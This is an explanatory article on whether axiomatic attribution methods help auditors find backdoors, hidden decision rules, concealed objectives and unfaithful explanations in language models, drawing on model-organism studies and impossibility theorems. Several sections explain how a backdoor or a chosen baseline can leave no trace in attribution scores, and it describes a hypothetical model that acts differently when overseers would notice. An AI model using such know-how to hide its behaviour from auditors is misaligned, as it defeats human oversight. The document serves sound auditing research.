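# Do axiomatic attribution guarantees help detect deceptive or hidden model reasoning?

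## Attribution methods, their axioms and the ways a model can hide its reasoning

Attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model by dividing it among the model's inputs or its internal parts. If a network rates a loan application as risky, an attribution method gives each field of the application a number for how much it contributed to that rating. Researchers have proposed dozens of these methods, which often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. One response is to write down axioms, which are properties that any sensible method should have, and then prove that a particular method satisfies them.

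The question is whether such proofs help with the harder job of finding what a model conceals. An auditor examining a model for unwanted behaviour may suspect that it reacts to a secret cue, pursues an aim it denies having, or gives false reasons for its answers. The auditor cannot rely on the model's own account in any of these cases, so a method with a mathematical guarantee looks attractive.

Attribution sometimes helps a little, but the axioms do not appear to be the reason. The most tightly controlled evidence comes from *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026), which trained 720 small language models to follow hidden decision rules and asked an AI agent to predict each model's decisions from ten examples. When the models gave no explanation of themselves, or a false one, gradient-based attribution raised the agent's accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. One of the two methods behind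 that gain scores each word by the length of a gradient. A length is never negative, so these scores cannot in general satisfy the best-known axiom, which requires them to add up to a change in the model's output. *Pando* did not test Integrated Gradients or Shapley values, the two methods with the strongest axiomatic credentials, so it does not show whether they would have done better.

### How the methods compute their scores

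Feature attribution gives a score to each input feature, such as a word or a pixel. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define it for a function F that turns an input x = (x₁, …, xₙ) into one number, such as the score of one class. An attribution is a list (a₁, …, aₙ) in which aᵢ is the contribution of feature i to F(x), relative to a baseline x′.

The baseline is a reference input that stands for "nothing there". When people blame an outcome on a cause, they implicitly compare it with what would have happened without that cause, and the baseline makes this comparison explicit. It is usually a black picture for images and often the all-zero embedding for text. An embedding is the list of numbers a language model uses to represent a word. No real word has the all-zero embedding, but Sundararajan and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that training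 tends to leave unimportant words with small embeddings.

The simplest score is the plain gradient, ∂F/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the output changes when feature i changes very slightly. A common variant, gradient × input, multiplies the gradient by the feature's value. Both use the slope only at the input x, so they can be badly wrong. One example is the one-variable function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so both methods give the model's only feature no credit, even though it alone produced the output.

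Integrated Gradients (IG) repairs this by averaging the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second half, so its average is 1/2. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the whole change in output. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points on the line. The first factor in the formula matters for auditing because it gives a score of zero to any feature with the same value in the input and the baseline, whatever the model does with that feature.

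Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 for sharing a joint payoff among players. In attribution the players are the features. Let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ w(S) × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], with w(S) = |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The weights have a simple reading. Put the features in a random order, add them one at a time, and note how much the output moves when i arrives; φᵢ is the average of that movement over all orders. The exact calculation needs 2ⁿ values of v, which becomes impractical beyond about 20 features, so most software samples.

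IG and Shapley values can differ sharply. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). IG assigns the entire output to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the straight line from baseline to input, while Shapley values split the output evenly between x₁ and x₂. They call preferring one answer over the other "somewhat subjective".

### The axioms

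Six axioms come up in arguments about these methods.

- Completeness: the scores add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, Σ aᵢ = F(x) − F(x′).
- Linearity: the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their scores, A(αF + βG) = αA(F) + βA(G).
- Dummy: a feature that never affects the output, whatever values the other features take, scores zero.
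- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in exactly one feature and the outputs differ, that feature has a non-zero score.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function receive the same attributions, however differently engineers have built them.
- Conservation: when a method passes relevance scores R back through the network, the total is the same at every layer, F(x) = … = Σ R⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = Σ R⁽ˡ⁾ = … = Σ R⁽¹⁾.

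Some papers use the name "sensitivity (b)" for dummy and "sensitivity (a)" for the axiom listed here as sensitivity.

A small additive model illustrates most of them. Let f = 2a + 3b, with a = 4, b = 1 and a baseline of zero for both. The output is 11 and the baseline output is 0, so a complete method's scores must sum to 11. The gradient with respect to a is 2 everywhere on the line from the baseline to the input, so IG gives a the score 4 × 2 = 8. It gives b the score 1 × 3 = 3, and the two scores sum to 11. The Shapley values are also 8 and 3, because a adds 8 to the output and b adds 3 whichever is added first. The plain gradients are 2 and 3, which sum to only 5 and rank b above a, although a contributed most of the output.

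If the model also receives a third input, c, which it ignores, the dummy axiom requires c's score to be zero. If the model is rewritten as a + (a + 3b) and computed in two stages, implementation invariance keeps the scores at 8 and 3. However, changing the baseline to a = 4, b = 0 reduces the total to distribute to 3, all of which goes to b. The score of a falls from 8 to 0, although the model uses a exactly as before.

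The conservation axiom comes from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts from the output and splits each unit's relevance among the units that feed it, layer by layer, back to the inputs. Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced the method in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015), where they warned that a decomposition that satisfies conservation is not necessarily unique or meaningful.

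The table sets the main methods against the axioms. A dash means that the method does not pass scores from layer to layer.

| Method | Completeness | Linearity | Dummy | Sensitivity | Implementation invariance | Conservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | no | yes | yes | no | yes | – |
| Gradient × input | for linear models | yes | yes | not always | yes | – |
| Integrated Gradients | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | – |
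| Shapley values, one fixed baseline | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | – |
| LRP | yes, with total F(x) | yes | depends on the rules | depends on the rules | no | yes |

Most entries in the table follow the matrix that Sarpong and Commey compiled from the literature. They mark implementation invariance as conditional for LRP. This table has "no" instead because Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two networks that compute the same function but receive different LRP scores, which is enough to refute a general guarantee.

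The condition "one fixed baseline" in the Shapley row matters because Shapley values depend on how the model's output is defined when a feature is "absent". Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, which introduced SHAP, proved that among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of feature contributions, only Shapley values satisfy completeness and two further properties. But the theorem takes v as given, and there are several ways to define it. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, examined the version that averages the model's output over data points sharing the features that are present. In one of their examples, the model computes y² and ignores a second feature, x. At x = 5, y = 5, the output exceeds its average by 22.5. In the data, x is 5 exactly when y is 5, so learning either one determines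 the output, and the method gives each feature 11.25. If x were a forbidden attribute, an auditor using this method would get a false alarm, despite the uniqueness theorem.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that other researchers found counterexamples to the original claim that IG is unique, and they prove replacement theorems from different sets of axioms. The table doesn't change, because IG already satisfied the axioms listed there.

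For a linear model, completeness, dummy and linearity together force the same scores as gradient × input, which are 8 and 3 in the example above. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) extend this result to smooth curved models in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*. Any method with those three properties and a mild stability condition gives feature i the gradient multiplied by (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), plus a remainder of size at most (L·d/2)·M, where d is the number of features, L measures how strongly the scores react to changes in the model, and M measures how sharply the model curves. They conclude that the axioms are too restrictive and may carry over the known faults of gradient × input. The bound is less informative for a model that changes its behaviour on a secret cue, because such a model contains an abrupt switch, which makes M very large.

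### Three things a model may hide

A backdoor is a behaviour trained into a model that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. Ordinary testing is likely to miss it because the model behaves normally without the trigger. Backdoors can also survive safety training, as earlier work cited by Zhong and colleagues found.

A concealed objective or decision rule shapes the model's outputs more broadly, and the model does not disclose it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained language models to have traits such as secret geopolitical loyalties or a disposition to oppose AI regulation. The models do not admit to these traits when asked. A decision rule is narrower than an objective and easier to state exactly. In one Pando scenario, a model is given ten facts about a situation and answers yes or no to whether a request violates a policy.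 Under one illustrative rule, the model answers yes when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. Someone who sees only the answers has to work out which of the ten facts affect them.

The third case concerns what the model writes about itself. Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain-of-thought, before answering. It is unfaithful when it misreports what drove the answer. Pando includes a similar case, in which some models learned to follow their yes or no with a confident reason drawn from an unrelated rule. In the policy scenario, such a model might answer yes "because" the user was unauthorised, the request was complex and the user's trust score was low, though none of these affected the decision. This text is more an explanation than a chain-of-thought because it comes after the answer, but the auditor faces the same problem.

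Attribution scores suit some of these cases better than others. A trigger is part of the input, so in principle the scores can identify it directly. For a decision rule, they can identify the relevant facts, but not the threshold of 70 or the requirement that all three conditions hold together. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address interactions between features or the logic a network uses. Scores expose a false explanation only if the auditor compares them with the explanation and notices that the two point to different facts. A secret loyalty is the hardest case because it may not correspond to any particular word in the prompt, so researchers turn to component attribution, which scores internal parts of the network such as neurons or attention heads.

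### Why detection needs planted secrets

Scoring a detection method requires knowing what there was to detect. The true reasons for an ordinary model's output are unknown, so an odd attribution could come from an odd model or a bad attribution method. Sundararajan and colleagues say they turned to axioms because every empirical test they could think of failed to distinguish a faulty model from a faulty attribution method.

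Researchers can also check an auditor's findings against a known answer by using model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known hidden behaviour. AuditBench consists of 56 model organisms covering 14 behaviours. Many readily generated confessions at first, which would have made the audit pointless, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained them further not to. Pando's models use hidden decision trees based on one to four of the ten facts, so Zhong and colleagues can check whether an auditor named the right facts as well as whether it predicted the right decisions.

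Tests that use planted secrets have weaknesses too. The way researchers plant a behaviour affects how easy it is to find. The AuditBench models trained on documents describing their behaviour were easier to audit than those trained on demonstrations of it. Pando uses a language model with only about two billion parameters, and its rules refer to neatly labelled facts. Zhong and colleagues argue that this simplicity makes failures more informative than successes, since a method that cannot recover a simple planted rule is unlikely to recover a real one. That seems right for rules, but less obviously right for a trait that a large model has picked up by itself during training.

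Model organisms also let researchers compare attribution with probes, interventions and plain questioning under the same conditions. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property, such as dishonesty, from a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. An intervention changes an input or an internal activation and measures how the output changes. Questioning the model takes little effort, so a method that looks inside it is worth using only if it finds something that questioning misses.

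### The argument to be tested

The case for using axiomatic attribution to find hidden reasoning rests on three premises.

1. The hidden factor affects the output on the input that the auditor examines.
2. An attribution that satisfies the axioms must register that effect.
3. The auditor can recognise what the scores show.

If all three hold, an attribution method with the right axioms will reveal the hidden reasoning.

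The first premise is about the model and the choice of input, and no axiom can guarantee it. For example, a backdoor may have no effect on a text that lacks the trigger.

The axioms support the second premise, but more weakly than the word "must" suggests. Sensitivity guarantees a non-zero score when the input and the baseline differ in one feature, but a sentence differs from an all-zero baseline in every word. In that case, Sarpong and Commey point out, completeness guarantees only that at least one feature has a non-zero score, which may not be the feature the auditor is looking for. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that methods that are both complete and linear, including IG and SHAP, can fail to beat random guessing about a model's behaviour.

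The third premise concerns the person or AI agent reading the scores. A high score for "logging is off" looks suspicious only to someone who knows that logging should be irrelevant. Sheshadri and colleagues observed this difficulty with other tools, some of which produced good evidence about a hidden behaviour but did not make the investigating agent more successful.

A successful audit would not by itself show that the axioms helped. A method that satisfies completeness may find a hidden rule for an unrelated reason, such as its use of gradients, which incomplete methods also use. To show that the axiom helped, an experiment has to compare a method that satisfies it with a similar one that does not, on the same models and with the same auditor.

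## Completeness and what a correct total leaves undetermined

The second premise is that an attribution must reflect a hidden factor's effect. Completeness supports this premise only by fixing the total of the scores. A correct total can mislead even in a model with one feature, where the total doesn't have to be divided among features.

### Four models with one feature

Suppose a model's output is a score for refusing a request, and its only input is a risk rating z. The baseline is z = 0, and the request under examination has z = 1. Four possible models all output 0 at the baseline:

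- The line is f(z) = z.
- The overshoot climbs to 1.5 at z = 0.5, then falls to 1 at z = 1.
- The plateau climbs to 1 at z = 0.5 and stays there.
- The peak climbs to 1 at z = 0.5, then falls back to 0 at z = 1.

Each model continues past z = 1 with the slope it has just before that point. With a single feature, completeness fixes the attribution at f(1) − f(0), which is 1 for the line, the overshoot and the plateau, and 0 for the peak. IG gives the same values.

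Yet a slightly higher rating raises the line's output, lowers the overshoot's and leaves the plateau's unchanged. The peak is the most worrying case for an auditor. Its output at z = 1 falls twice as steeply as the line rises, but its score of 0 looks like evidence that the model ignores the rating.

A different axiomatic method would not help. Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove that if a model uses only one of its features, any method that satisfies completeness and the dummy axiom must give that feature a score of f(input) − f(baseline) and every other feature a score of zero.

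The score measures exactly how much the output would change if the auditor replaced the rating with its baseline value. The mistake is treating it as evidence about something else, such as whether, or in which direction, the model responds to the rating near this input.

### The choice of baseline

Moving the baseline changes the total, so it also changes every complete method's scores. The table shows the four models again, with a second baseline at z = 0.5.

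| Model | Slope at the input | Attribution, baseline 0 | Attribution, baseline 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Overshoot | −1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Plateau | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Peak | −2 | 0 | −1 |

With the baseline at 0.5, every attribution has the same sign as the slope, because none of the models bends between 0.5 and 1. An auditor would have needed to know where the bends were to plan this, and the mismatch in sign would return for a model with a bend at 0.75.

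One set of scores also cannot satisfy completeness for both baselines if the model's outputs at them differ, because the scores would have to sum to two different totals. Sarpong and Commey argue more generally that every additive method depends on a similar choice of reference input, path or distribution of perturbed inputs. They want researchers to report those choices along with the scores.

A poor choice of baseline can hide what an auditor is looking for. Suppose a model has a secret reason to refuse a certain request, but also refuses the blank prompt used as the baseline because it makes no sense. The two outputs are nearly equal, so the scores must sum to roughly zero. The secret reason then gets either a small score or a large one that other scores cancel.

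### Several features sharing one total

With n features, completeness is one equation with n unknowns. A rule that gave every feature the same share, (F(x) − F(x′))/n, would satisfy completeness, linearity, sensitivity and implementation invariance without showing which features matter, and only the dummy axiom excludes it.

Sensible attribution methods also leave ambiguities. Let x₁ be 1 if a particular word is in the prompt and 0 if it is absent, let x₂ do the same for a second word, and let the baseline contain neither word. The next table compares three ways the two words could trigger a hidden behaviour.

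| How the words act | Output | Score of each word | Drop in output after removing one word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are necessary | x₁x₂ | ½ | 1 |
| Each adds half | (x₁ + x₂)/2 | ½ | ½ |
| Either is enough | x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ | ½ | 0 |

In all three cases, the output goes from 0 to 1 and the two words are interchangeable, so any complete method that treats interchangeable features alike, such as IG or Shapley values, gives each word ½. These scores help an auditor by correctly identifying the two words, but the auditor can't tell from them whether deleting one word will eliminate the behaviour, halve it or leave it unchanged.

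### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues turned the one-feature problem into a theorem about statistical tests. An auditor chooses an input x, a feature j and a distance δ, and wants to know how the output behaves while feature j stays within δ of its current value. The first hypothesis is that the output follows some pattern g⁰ in that neighbourhood, such as staying constant. The second is that it follows a different pattern g¹, such as rising. The auditor sees only the attribution scores and uses a rule h to turn them into a probability of rejecting the first hypothesis.

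Two numbers measure how good the rule is. Specificity is the probability of correctly keeping the first hypothesis, taken at its lowest over all models that follow g⁰. Sensitivity, which here has nothing to do with the axiom of that name, is the probability of correctly rejecting it, taken at its lowest over all models that follow g¹. A rule that ignores the model and rejects with a fixed probability τ has sensitivity τ and specificity 1 − τ, so the two sum to 1. The theorem is that no rule based on a complete and linear method can beat this:

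specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Here, an attribution method is "linear" if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. This property follows from the linearity and dummy axioms together, and both IG and SHAP satisfy it.

The theorem requires two assumptions. First, feature j can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline lies at least partly outside that neighbourhood. Bilodeau and colleagues expect the proof to extend to discrete inputs with more than a few possible values. Second, the model class includes models that follow the chosen pattern near the input and continue piecewise linearly elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this.

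The proof uses two models that behave differently near the input but have the same attribution. The input is 1, the baseline is 0 and the neighbourhood runs from 0.9 to 1.1. Model A outputs 1 everywhere, so it ignores the feature. Model B's output falls from 1 at z = 0 to 0.9 at z = 0.9, then rises with a slope of 1 through the whole neighbourhood. Both models output 1 at the baseline and at the input, so both have an attribution of 0. Any rule the auditor uses therefore rejects the first hypothesis with the same probability p for both models. Specificity is then at most 1 − p and sensitivity at most p, so their sum is at most 1.

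Changing the slope of the segment between the neighbourhood and the baseline can give a model any score, not just 0, without changing how it behaves near the input. The argument extends to additive models with many features, because linearity reduces them to collections of one-feature models. The construction also produces false alarms, because two models that are identical near the input can have very different scores.

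### Spurious features and hidden cues

A spurious feature is one that a model ought to ignore, such as a hospital's watermark on an X-ray. Bilodeau and colleagues formalize the problem by asking the auditor to determine whether a model's output stays the same as the feature moves through a small range or changes by at least ε. The theorem applies directly to this task, so complete and linear scores cannot guarantee better results than random guessing.

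This is the closest the theory comes to a hidden cue, but it doesn't fit one exactly. A trigger word is either present or absent, and the natural test is to remove it. If removing the word means setting it to its baseline value, the baseline falls inside the range of interest and the theorem's first assumption fails. A complete and linear score then gives the exact effect of removal for an additive model, but it may not when words interact, as the three trigger rules above show. The theorem applies more directly to cues that vary by degree, such as a pixel's brightness or an amount of money.

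### Experiments with trained networks

The theorem doesn't settle whether attribution works better on models produced by ordinary training. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of them tabular (on subjects such as credit approval and chess outcomes) and three of them image collections. For 20 test examples per network, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the output changed.

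This gave known answers for two tasks. The spurious-feature task tested whether a large absolute score identified influential features, where a feature counted as influential if moving it made the output vary more than in 80% of a set of reference cases. The other task tested whether the sign and size of the score showed which direction of change in the feature would increase the output.

SHAP and IG were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Three simpler methods sometimes did much better on tabular data: plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over slightly noisy copies of the input), and LIME (which fits a linear model to the outputs near the input). But they also failed in many cases, and every method was near chance on images. IG generally did worse with an all-zero baseline (the average input after rescaling) than with every feature set to its minimum. It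 was often near chance with either baseline, though, and there was no way to tell beforehand which would suit a task.

These results show that the problem also occurs in functions that were not designed to cause it. They are weaker evidence about hidden behavior that someone has planted in a model, because the networks were small, none contained a trigger, and the features in the image experiments were single pixels, which seldom matter much by themselves. A trigger that determines the whole output should be easier to spot than a pixel.

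### Why gradients can do better, and what querying costs

The gradient measures how a model responds to small changes near the input, which is what the auditor wants to know. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, in a small enough neighbourhood, a rule based on the plain gradient can distinguish a model that responds to a feature from one that barely does, with specificity and sensitivity both equal to 1. Complete and linear methods do not improve as the neighbourhood shrinks, because their scores still depend on the output at a distant baseline, so completeness is a disadvantage in this task.

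Gradients still give no credit to a feature whose effect has levelled off, as on the plateau, so they are not better in general. They suit questions about small changes, and a search for a hidden cue may or may not be one of those. Still, the success of gradient lengths in Pando is less surprising if detection doesn't require completeness.

The alternative that Bilodeau and colleagues propose is to query the model repeatedly. The auditor tries n random values of the feature within the range δ and flags the feature if the output moves. Suppose the output can change by at most L per unit change in the feature. To reach a change of ε and come back, it needs a stretch of values about 2ε/L wide, so each random value has a chance of about 2ε/(Lδ) of landing there. This gives a specificity of 1 and

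sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

For L = 1, a 5% range and a 1% change in output, each query has a 40% chance of success, and five queries bring the sensitivity to 92%. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that have to change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a sensitivity above 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries. At the same rate of growth, twenty features would take around 200 million.

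An auditor who already suspects a particular feature can test it with few queries, but searching blindly for a long trigger this way is infeasible. Querying also requires a limit, L, on how steeply the output can change, and a backdoor that switches abruptly would make L very large. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude more broadly that researchers should define a task precisely and then build a method for it. Matryoshka Attribution follows this approach, optimising for a task instead of satisfying axioms.

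### Does the worst case matter?

The theorem is a worst-case result. Specificity and sensitivity are minimums over a large class of models, so a rule could fail on a few strange models and work on the rest. Bilodeau and colleagues defend this worst-case standard by arguing that ordinary statistical tests have to meet it too. They also give an average-case result for models of the form f(x) = axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1, for a range of baselines, the sign of a complete and linear attribution disagrees with the sign of the slope at least a quarter of the time.

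The case n = 2 shows the problem. Let the baseline values X average zero and their squares average slightly more than ½. The slope at x = 1 is positive whenever a exceeds ½, but the attribution is positive only when a exceeds 2. The signs therefore agree in about 71% of draws, barely more than the 69% in which always answering "falling" would be right.

The attribution in this example equals a(1 − E[X²]) − 1, where E[X²] is the average square of the baseline values. However, an auditor who knew that the model had the form ax² − x could solve for a and recover the model exactly. The attribution's usefulness therefore depends on what the auditor already knows about the model.

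Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) make this dependence precise in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*. They start with the class of models that the auditor considers possible. Knowing the model's prediction for one input narrows the class to models that make that prediction, and an explanation may narrow it further. They call the explanation informative if, for some random samples of other inputs, it rules out a pattern of outputs that the prediction alone allowed. This is a weak requirement, because an explanation can meet it by ruling out only a few patterns in a tiny region of inputs.

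Common attribution methods are still uninformative for rich classes of models. A gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, even with a limit on its steepness, because a tiny wiggle can determine the slope at one point. It becomes informative if there is also a limit on how fast the slope can change. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for trees with a known maximum depth. It is uninformative even for sums of deep one-feature trees, where it recovers each feature's contribution exactly. These negative results hold for any finite number of explanations, so explaining more inputs does not help.

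This gives some support to the reply that trained models may be more regular than the models the theorem allows. Taimeskhanov and Garreau's bound also supports it, since it keeps complete methods close to gradient × input when a model has little curvature. But limiting a model's steepness alone is not enough to avoid the impossibility theorem, because Bilodeau and colleagues' counterexamples can satisfy such a limit.

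The auditor also has to know that the model is regular, which is hard to assume of a model that may have hidden behaviour. A backdoor is a sharp exception in a small part of the input space, so a guarantee that the model has no sharp exceptions would come close to settling the audit in advance. Someone who hides a behaviour deliberately can also choose a model that is hard to audit, which makes the worst case more relevant here than it is to a developer looking for bugs. The worst case seems less relevant to behaviour that the model learned by accident.

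Attribution can still be a useful source of leads. Günther and colleagues accept that uninformative explanations can help with debugging and exploration, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm. An auditor can follow up a high score with an experiment on the model. A low score is harder to use, because completeness doesn't justify ruling out the feature.

### Correlated features and retrained models

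*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves a similar-sounding result about a different problem. When features are collinear, meaning strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful ranking follows the attribution scores of the model in question, a stable one is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce, and a complete one puts every pair of features in order. Completeness in this sense is unrelated to scores adding up to a total.

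The theorem assumes that for any two collinear features, training can produce one model that scores the first higher and another that scores the second higher. The proof then takes a few lines. A complete ranking has to put one feature ahead, and a stable ranking keeps it ahead for both models, so the ranking contradicts the scores of one of them. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step. (They also describe Bilodeau and colleagues as proving that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, which is a mistake, since IG and SHAP have both properties.)

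The assumption often holds in practice. Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 public datasets. In 68% of the datasets, at least one correlated pair of features swapped places in more than 10% of the models. In a breast-cancer dataset, two measurements of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places 48% of the time. Correlation alone was not enough to cause swaps in a set of consumer loans, where three correlated pairs kept their order throughout because one feature in each pair clearly mattered more.

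The completeness axiom does not seem to cause the unstable feature orders. When two features share a fixed total within a single model, one can gain only if the other loses, which doubles the variance of the difference between them. Across retrained models the total varies, so this constraint disappears. On the breast-cancer data, SHAP gave unstable orders for 41% of feature pairs. Permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values and produces scores that need not add up to a fixed total, gave unstable orders for 91%. Caraker and colleagues attribute the difference to SHAP's averaging over sets of features, not to its sum rule.

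The theorem implies very little for an auditor with one fixed model. Sorting that model's scores gives a ranking that is faithful and, apart from ties, complete. The ranking fails only on stability, which concerns other models. If retraining produces a model that relies on postcode instead of income, a change in the ranking may correctly reflect that difference. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that their result describes the set of models that training could produce, not a single deployed one. Their remedy is to average scores over 25 or more retrained models, which could hinder a search for hidden reasoning, because the retrained models may not share that reasoning and averaging would dilute the evidence of it.

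Correlation can also cause a different problem within a single fixed model. Günther and colleagues consider two features that are always equal in real data. The common method of computing SHAP values combines one feature's value with unrelated values of the other, so the scores depend on the model's outputs for inputs that never occur. Changing the model only on those inputs changes the scores but leaves every real output the same. The scores still add up to the correct total, but someone who controls the model could use such changes to make a feature it relies on look harmless.

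## Implementation invariance and backdoors that are not triggered

Attribution scores that change when a model's outputs change still describe the function the model computes, even if those outputs are for inputs that never occur. Implementation invariance concerns a different kind of change, in which engineers rebuild a network without changing any of its outputs. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) states that the scores should not depend on "any particular way it is coded up".

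### The case for the axiom

Sundararajan and colleagues point out that the idea of giving inputs credit for an output does not involve implementation details. They also had a practical reason for requiring implementation invariance. A network often has more parameters than it needs, so two training runs can reach different weights that compute the same function. Any difference between their explanations would reflect an accident of training. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) gives a similar reason, and papers still present the axiom as an advantage of new methods. For example, *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) includes a proof that the axiom holds for a variant of IG that follows a causal graph.

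Gradients satisfy the axiom because a slope belongs to the function. If a network computes h from g and then f from h, the chain rule gives ∂f/∂g = ∂f/∂h × ∂h/∂g, so the intermediate step h makes no difference to the result. The chain rule does not generally hold for the finite differences that LRP and DeepLIFT use in place of slopes. (DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation at the baseline and passes the differences back layer by layer.)

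Sundararajan and colleagues show the problem with two small networks. One outputs ReLU(h) and the other outputs ReLU(k), where

h = ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂) and k = ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)

The two networks differ only in where they subtract the 1. The values of h and k differ only when x₁ is below 1, and both networks output 0 there, so they compute the same function. At the input (3, 1), with baseline (0, 0), both output 1, and IG gives x₁ a score of 1.5 and x₂ a score of −0.5 in both networks. DeepLIFT gives the same scores for the first network, because h rises by 2 while the output rises by only 1, so DeepLIFT halves the contributions of 3 and −1. In the second network, k and the output both rise by 1, so DeepLIFT keeps the full contributions of 2 and −1 as the scores.

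*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) describes a worse case. An image classifier takes a grid of pictures as input, and each class output depends on one cell of the grid. The researchers added a layer in which the contributions from the other cells cancel, which left every output unchanged. But a common LRP rule passes relevance back only along positive contributions. It therefore ignored the cancellation and gave nearly all the relevance to cells that had no effect on the output, which would mislead an auditor who trusted the map.

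### What an invariant method cannot distinguish

The axiom also limits what an auditor can detect. By definition, an invariant method gives the same scores to any two networks that compute the same function, so an auditor who has only those scores must reach the same verdict on both. Suppose one network refuses a request when it computes that the request is harmful, and another refuses when it computes that its overseers would notice a harmful answer. If these two conditions coincide on every input, no invariant method can distinguish the networks.

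The same reasoning, also derived here, shows that such a method gains little from access to the model's internals. Its scores depend only on the function, so someone with unlimited queries could in principle compute them from outputs alone. IG uses gradients, but these can be approximated by making small changes to the input and measuring how the output changes. White-box access makes the calculation faster but adds no information about the mechanism.

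A difference that never affects any output may still matter if someone later changes the model, though it is probably harmless in a frozen model whose outputs are all that matter. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) studied small networks that turn a pixel's coordinates into a colour, so that a single picture shows a network's output for the whole input space. One network came from an open-ended evolutionary search and produced a picture of a skull. They trained another by ordinary gradient descent to produce the same picture. The two networks had radically different internal representations. Changing individual weights in the evolved network tended to vary the picture in meaningful ways, while changing them in the trained network did so much less.

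*Not all solutions are created equal* (2025) shows mathematically that deep linear networks that compute the same function can differ in their sensitivity to noise. Two models that an implementation-invariant method cannot distinguish might therefore behave differently after fine-tuning or compression.

The reply also fails when the question is whether a model's explanation of its own steps is true. Two networks could behave identically, giving the same answer to a sum and the same account of carrying a digit, although one carries digits and the other has memorised the answer. The second network's explanation would be unfaithful.

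An auditor, however, never sees a model's output on every possible input. The two refusing networks might agree on thousands of test requests and disagree on a harmful one that overseers would miss. Implementation invariance does not apply in this case, because the networks compute different functions. Whether their attribution scores differ depends on which inputs the attribution method evaluates them on.

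### A trigger that leaves no mark

IG uses only the gradients along the line from the baseline to the input, so a backdoor that is inactive on and near that line doesn't affect the scores. We derive this from the axioms and the formula for IG. We can write the backdoored model as G = F + B, where F is a clean model and B is what the backdoor adds to the output. By linearity, IG's scores for G are its scores for F plus its scores for B. If B is zero on the line and near it, its gradient along the line is also zero. B's scores are then all zero, and G has the same scores as F.

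The following example, constructed here, has an ordinary feature x and a trigger t:

f(x, t) = x + 5 max(0, t − 0.5)

The trigger does nothing until t passes 0.5. A clean model would output x. The table gives IG's scores for x and t, in that order.

| Input (x, t) | Baseline | Clean model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 1, 0 | 1, 2.5 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1, 0 | 1, −2.5 |

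In the first row, t is 0 all along the line, so nothing distinguishes the two models. In the second row, the gradient with respect to t is 0 for the first half of the line and 5 for the second half, so it averages 2.5. The scores sum to 3.5, which is the model's output. The third row shows that a trigger in the baseline would also expose the backdoor, but an auditor would have to know the trigger to put it there.

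IG satisfies completeness in every row. In the first row, the trigger has no effect, so the correct total is 1 for both models. The two models' scores would still match if we tested a thousand more inputs without the trigger.

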